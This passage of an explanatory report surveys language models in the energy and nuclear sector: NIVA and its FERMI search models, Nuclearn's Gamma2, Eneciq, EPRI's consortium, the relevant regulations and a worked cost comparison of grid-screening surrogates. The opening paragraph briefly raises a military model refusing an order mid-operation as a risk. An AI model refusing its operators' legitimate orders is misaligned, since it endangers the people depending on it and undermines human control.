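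For an army this may be the right choice. An elected government is accountable for its use of force, and a model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation could get people killed. But someone then has to do the work behind the supplier's limits, which in Anthropic's case included finding out where the model is unreliable. The Pentagon has the staff to attempt this, but a smaller ministry that takes control of its own model may not. Its suppliers may also become less candid, because companies have a reason to say nothing if they can lose government business by insisting that a model is not ready for a task.

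## How do energy companies and their regulators choose?

Power companies also use language models mainly for reading and writing, but vendors sell them many of these tools as specialised products. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that AI tools were offered for nearly all of the country's 94 nuclear reactors this year and accepted for most of them. The vendors say much more about the nuclear documents these tools use than about which language model writes the answers.

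### A search tool for the nuclear fleet

The largest project is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). After a competitive process that began in 2025, three industry bodies chose Atomic Canyon to develop it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). The three bodies were EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which plant operators share safety standards and experience. After a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon opened NIVA in August 2026 to all US commercial plants that belong to these bodies.

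World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes NIVA's two working parts. One answers questions using regulations, industry guidance and EPRI reports. The other searches records of past events at nuclear plants and lets staff ask about the results. The buyers also wanted security and protection of members' intellectual property, which Austin (2026) lists among the aims in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a set of EPRI slides for a symposium at the US nuclear regulator. Austin also notes that all the screenshots in the slides show unverified output.

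NIVA's search engine is FERMI, Atomic Canyon's family of nuclear models. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company trained FERMI exclusively on 53 million pages of nuclear documents. But the model card for an open version, *fermi-bert-512*, lists a pretraining mix of 40% Wikipedia, 30% books and 30% documents from the regulator's archive. That version is not strictly a domain model, because 70% of its pretraining text was general. The version in NIVA may have a different mix.

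Atomic Canyon then used MS MARCO, a large set of questions and passages from general web search, to train FERMI for search. FERMI's nuclear specialisation therefore comes from the earlier training and from a custom vocabulary, in which a term like "NRC" is a single token. FERMI turns each question and document into a list of vocabulary terms with weights. A program scores a match by multiplying the question's and document's weights for each shared term and adding the results.

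In an invented example, a question has the weights "seal" 1.5, "leak" 1.2 and "pump" 0.8, and a document has "seal" 1.0, "leak" 1.0 and "pump" 0.5. Multiplying the matching weights and adding the results gives a score of 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 3.1. An engineer can see that "seal" contributed most, so this part of NIVA is easier to audit than most neural networks. However, the engineer can't tell from the weights why the network gave "seal" the weight it did.

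Atomic Canyon's *fermi-1024* compares two FERMI versions with a general search model of the same type. On a nuclear search test, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the first ten results, the FERMI versions scored 0.74 and 0.72 and the general model 0.64. On a group of general search tests, all three scored 0.46. Specialisation apparently improved nuclear search without making ordinary search worse, though Atomic Canyon wrote the nuclear test itself. In September 2025, Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* described a lack of standard tests for nuclear AI products. Atomic Canyon is developing some with Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a public laboratory, so a supplier is still helping to write the tests.

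FERMI finds passages, and another model has to write the answers. World Nuclear News' account of the launch doesn't name that second model, which can invent a fact or leave out a condition even when FERMI has found the right page. Staff can check the citations in NIVA's answers, but a citation to a real page doesn't prove that the page supports the answer.

### What other suppliers disclose

Nuclearn, another American company, does name the model that writes its answers. *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) describes Gamma2 as a language model with 32 billion weights, in use at 23 reactors in June 2025. Plants can run it on their own premises, including on air-gapped machines. Staff use it to investigate faults, draft procedures and search safety documents. Oxford reports that it cut the time for some of this work by as much as 98%, but describes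 no test that buyers could use to check the figure.

Oxford also reports that Nuclearn trained Gamma2 on more than four terabytes of data, but doesn't say whether Nuclearn started from an existing model. The amount of data isn't enough to tell. At 3,000 characters a page, the regulator's 53 million pages would come to only about 160 gigabytes of plain text, so much of the four terabytes may be scanned images or other material.

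Nuclearn was more open about SPARK-mini-base, an earlier and much smaller model. It is an adapted model, which Nuclearn made by further training Microsoft's general model Phi-3-mini on 35 billion tokens of public nuclear text. Gamma2 may be adapted too, but how Nuclearn built an earlier model is only weak evidence, so a utility that needs to know would have to ask Nuclearn.

Nuclearn's statements about errors also differ. Co-founder Jerrold Vincent told Nuclear Engineering International that the company's AI "doesn't hallucinate" because it searches verified documents. Nuclearn warns on the model card for SPARK-mini-base that the model makes factual and logical mistakes "like every LM". Retrieval reduces such mistakes but can't rule them out, and Vincent expects staff to verify and edit the output.

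The Emirates Nuclear Energy Company launched an assistant called Eneciq with the Abu Dhabi company Presight in October 2025. MEA Tech Watch's *Emirates Nuclear Energy Company and Presight Co-Develop ‘Eneciq’ AI Platform* (2025) describes it as a sovereign platform that summarises reports, extracts information from risk assessments and automates office work. It runs in the company's own cloud, separately from all reactor systems. The article doesn't identify the underlying model, so Eneciq could be sovereign in its data and hosting but depend on another developer for its weights.

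The Open Power AI Consortium, which EPRI launched in March 2025 with utilities, grid operators and technology companies, has wider aims. NVIDIA says that it, EPRI and the start-up Articul8 are developing language models trained on EPRI's proprietary data, and that they used hundreds of graphics processors for the first version. The consortium hopes the models will help make interconnection studies at least five times faster. These studies examine whether a new generator can safely join the grid, and they can take up to four years. Other planned uses include permits and applications to change electricity rates.

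Utility Dive reports that members can also try out AI uses in a controlled environment. The task list for EPRI's *Domain-specific Model Work Group* includes both open-source and proprietary versions of the model. None of these three sources names a base model.

| Product | Main use | Model that writes the answers | Its base | Link to plant control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA | Searching nuclear documents and event records | Not named | Not named | None reported |
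| Gamma2 | Fault investigations, procedures, safety documents | Gamma2 | Not named | None reported |
| Eneciq | Reports and office work | Not named | Not named | Separate from reactor systems |
| Open Power AI Consortium | Grid studies, permits, rate applications (planned) | The consortium's own models | Not named | None among the announced uses |

Developers who disclose a base model have usually adapted a general one. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) describes an energy model that was adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and outperformed it on most of the energy tasks tested. A Korean nuclear model with 27 billion weights started from Google's Gemma 3, according to Featherless' *AtomicGPT-gemma3-27b*. The textbook model at Ontario Power Generation is an exception because it was trained from scratch.

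Some nuclear operators are content with a general product. Southern Nuclear's staff build their own assistants with Microsoft's Copilot, and *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports thousands of documented uses in maintenance, operations, safety and other work. The nuclear industry has therefore not settled on specialised models, even for similar office tasks.

### Moving towards the control room

IEEE Spectrum stresses that the NIVA and Nuclearn language models give their answers to people and are not used to operate the plants. For now, this separation probably protects the reactors more than the choice of training data does. A wrong answer can still cause harm, but only if an employee acts on it.

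The separation is likely to shrink. EPRI is leading work on a third part of NIVA, for troubleshooting (EPRI, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International describes a tool that will suggest possible equipment failures and guide staff through complex technical questions step by step. Atomic Canyon planned to start a restricted pilot by the end of 2026 to test the tool's diagnostic logic.

That job is much harder to test than search. For search, a program can check whether a citation exists, and an engineer can check whether the cited page supports the advice. But a tool can overlook the real cause of a fault even if every page it cites is correct. Testers would need past faults with known causes, including some for which the usual explanation was wrong.

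Nuclearn is working with GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear plant simulators. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports plans to use simulator data for AI that supports operators' decisions and looks for early signs of equipment trouble. Simulators can generate many examples of rare accidents, which plant records can't provide. But a model trained on this data can learn the simulators' errors, and an emergency leaves little time to check the citations behind a model's advice.

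### What the rules require

Four sets of rules or guidance bear on these choices. They call for evidence or safeguards that depend mostly on what the system does, and none directs an energy company to use a domain model.

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in managing or operating electricity, gas, heating or water supply. The Act's explanatory text describes such components as protecting people, property or the infrastructure without being needed for the infrastructure to run. A system that monitors pressure and warns of a dangerous rise would probably qualify, but a tool that searches old maintenance reports probably would not.

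The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. The provider also has to design it for human oversight and show that it is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Providers of systems for energy supply can generally assess their own compliance instead of hiring an outside body. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems.

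Training data is easier to document for a domain model than for an adapted general model, whose base may be poorly documented. The EU AI Act helps a little by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to give technical information to companies that build on them. But if a utility turns a general system that is not high-risk into a safety component, the utility takes on the provider's duties.

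The Act makes one explicit allowance for narrow uses. Some systems in the high-risk fields are not classified as high-risk if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption depends on the task, not the model, so a general model that only sorts incoming documents could qualify, while a small classifier trained only on pump data could remain high-risk if it protects people from an explosion.

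**CIP-013** is a supply-chain security standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory rules for the bulk power grid. It applies to computer systems with a high or medium potential impact on that grid. Broadly, a device falls within NERC's rules if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A tool for real-time grid decisions could meet this test, while an assistant for permit applications would not. Nuclear plants' own systems mostly come under the nuclear regulator instead.

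A utility needs a plan for judging the risks of a vendor's products and of switching vendors. The plan must cover how vendors report security incidents and known weaknesses, how the utility checks that software is genuine and unaltered, and how it controls vendors' remote access. One way to check an AI model would be to verify the hash of its weights.

None of this tests whether the model gives correct answers. A well-run vendor could still supply a genuine, unaltered file containing a grid surrogate that approves every dangerous plan. CIP-013 also makes building a model in-house simpler in one respect, because the utility has no model vendor to assess. That advantage comes from control, so it would apply equally to a broad model the utility built itself.

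**The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission** has no separate licensing rule for AI. An operator that wants to use AI in a plant's safety equipment must meet the existing requirements for design changes, quality assurance and cybersecurity. The commission's AI strategy for 2023–2027 is mainly a plan to prepare its staff for such applications. It describes levels of autonomy from 0, where a plant uses no AI, to 4, where a machine makes decisions without human intervention.

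In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear work. They advise developers to consider how much autonomy a system has and how serious its failure would be. A search assistant whose answers an engineer checks is low on both. A controller that moves control rods or coolant valves is high on both, even if it is a tiny network trained on one reactor.

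The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is advice rather than law. Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether a particular use in operational technology is justified, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It comes closest to favouring one kind of model when it warns against using language models, as opposed to conventional predictive models, for safety decisions. That warning applies to a language model trained only on reactor manuals as well as to ChatGPT.

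These rules favor small numerical models, which an operator can test and document more easily. A language model benefits much less from a narrow training set. The rules also don't fully cover the assistants now in use, because most of the strict duties apply only when a system affects safety or real-time operation. An engineer who relies on a document assistant to write a maintenance procedure may introduce its errors into the plant without the assistant counting as a safety component.

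### The Genesis Mission

Government research policy favours specialised models more openly. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that started the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. The order requires the department to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI agents, simulations and "domain-specific foundation models". The mission's priority fields include nuclear fission and fusion.

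The order doesn't present these models as safer than general ones, and it doesn't regulate what utilities buy. In December 2025, the department announced agreements to support the mission with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make general models.

The order asked for a list of at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days and a first working demonstration of the platform on at least one of them within 270 days, by late August 2026. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (February 2026) reports that the department published 26 challenges, including nuclear construction times and grid planning. It also reports that Idaho National Laboratory and NVIDIA are working on PROMETHEUS, which is meant to demonstrate an autonomous, AI-driven nuclear reactor.

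At that stage, the mission's energy work was more a set of goals and partnerships than finished models a plant could buy. PROMETHEUS still differs notably from NIVA and Gamma2 because it would have AI control a reactor rather than handle its documents. A test reactor is a sensible place to try this, but success there would mainly be evidence about that reactor and its controller. A commercial plant would have to gather its own evidence.

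### A worked comparison: screening grid failures

A utility choosing a model for one job can compare the options more exactly. Suppose its grid has 3,000 lines and generators, and every 15 minutes it wants to know which of the roughly 4.5 million possible pairs of failures would overload something. Apart from that count of pairs, the figures below are illustrative.

A conventional solver takes 0.1 seconds per pair, so the utility needs 500 processors to finish in time. A surrogate is 28 times faster, about the speed-up that GENCO's developers reported. The surrogate screens every pair, and the solver then recalculates the flagged ones. One pair in 1,000 is dangerous, or 4,500 in total.

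The utility can choose how readily the surrogate raises an alarm. The normal setting flags 1% of the harmless pairs and misses 2% of the dangerous ones, while the cautious setting flags 10% and misses 0.2%.

| Illustrative figures | Solver alone | Surrogate, normal setting | Surrogate, cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the solver must calculate | 4.5 million | 49,000 | 454,000 |
| Dangerous pairs missed | 0 | 90 | 9 |
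| Processors needed | 500 | 24 | 69 |

The cautious setting saves 431 processors. At five cents per processor-hour, that is about $190,000 a year, which might not pay for the people who maintain the surrogate. The utility could instead buy more computing and catch everything the solver can find.

The cautious surrogate becomes worth having if the utility wants to screen all 4.5 billion combinations of three failures once a day. Under the same assumptions, the solver alone would need about 5,200 processors and the surrogate about 710, so the surrogate would save nearly $2 million a year. But it would also miss about 9,000 dangerous combinations a day. A network of the kind that Christianson and colleagues train never to pass a dangerous case would be more attractive here, even if it raised more false alarms.

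A language model is a poor choice for the calculation. At two seconds a pair, one copy would need 104 days for one round of pairs. It could instead pick the right grid file, list the equipment, start the solver and summarise the results. The solver would do the physics calculations, and the main danger would be a badly prepared study. A short program can compare the model's list with the utility's inventory to catch a missing power line, but it won't catch the error if both are out of date.

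The next table compares three designs for this use. In the second and third, the language model only prepares the study and reports on it.

| Illustrative comparison | Surrogate built by the utility | Adapted open-weight model with a solver | Hosted general model with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Misses 0.2–2% of dangerous pairs | The solver's, if the study is set up correctly | The solver's, if the study is set up correctly |
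| Proof available | No missed dangerous cases, but only for specially designed networks | None for the language model; a program can check its list of cases | None for the language model; a program can check its list of cases |
| Cost of testing | 83 processor-hours, about $4 | 250 hours of engineers' time | 250 hours of engineers' time |
| When to repeat the tests | After retraining or a change to the grid | After retraining or a change of base | Whenever the developer changes the model |
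| Dependence on a supplier | Low | The base's developer, for a better base | The developer, for the service and all updates |
| Staff needed | Two power engineers and a machine-learning engineer | One power engineer and a machine-learning engineer | One power engineer |

Both testing estimates assume 3,000 trials. The surrogate has to be tested on dangerous pairs, and the utility would have to solve about three million random pairs to find 3,000 of them. This takes 83 processor-hours, so even a full retest after every new line would need little computing time. On the cautious setting, the surrogate would probably miss about six of the 3,000. For a language model, the trials are requests for a study, and an engineer would need about five minutes to write each request and its correct list of cases.

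The hosted model needs the fewest staff, but the utility must send details of its grid to another company, which security rules may forbid. The adapted model can stay on the utility's machines. It is worth the extra engineer only if sector training makes it noticeably better at preparing studies, and the utility can test this by giving the same 3,000 requests to the unadapted base model.

The surrogate's low running costs exclude the cost of building it. Its developers need simulated cases, a way to handle conditions outside the training range, and someone who can tell when a new substation has made the old tests invalid. A small utility might sensibly keep its solver, rent more processors on difficult days, and use a language model only to write up the results. A large grid operator that screens triples every day has a much stronger reason to pay for a surrogate.
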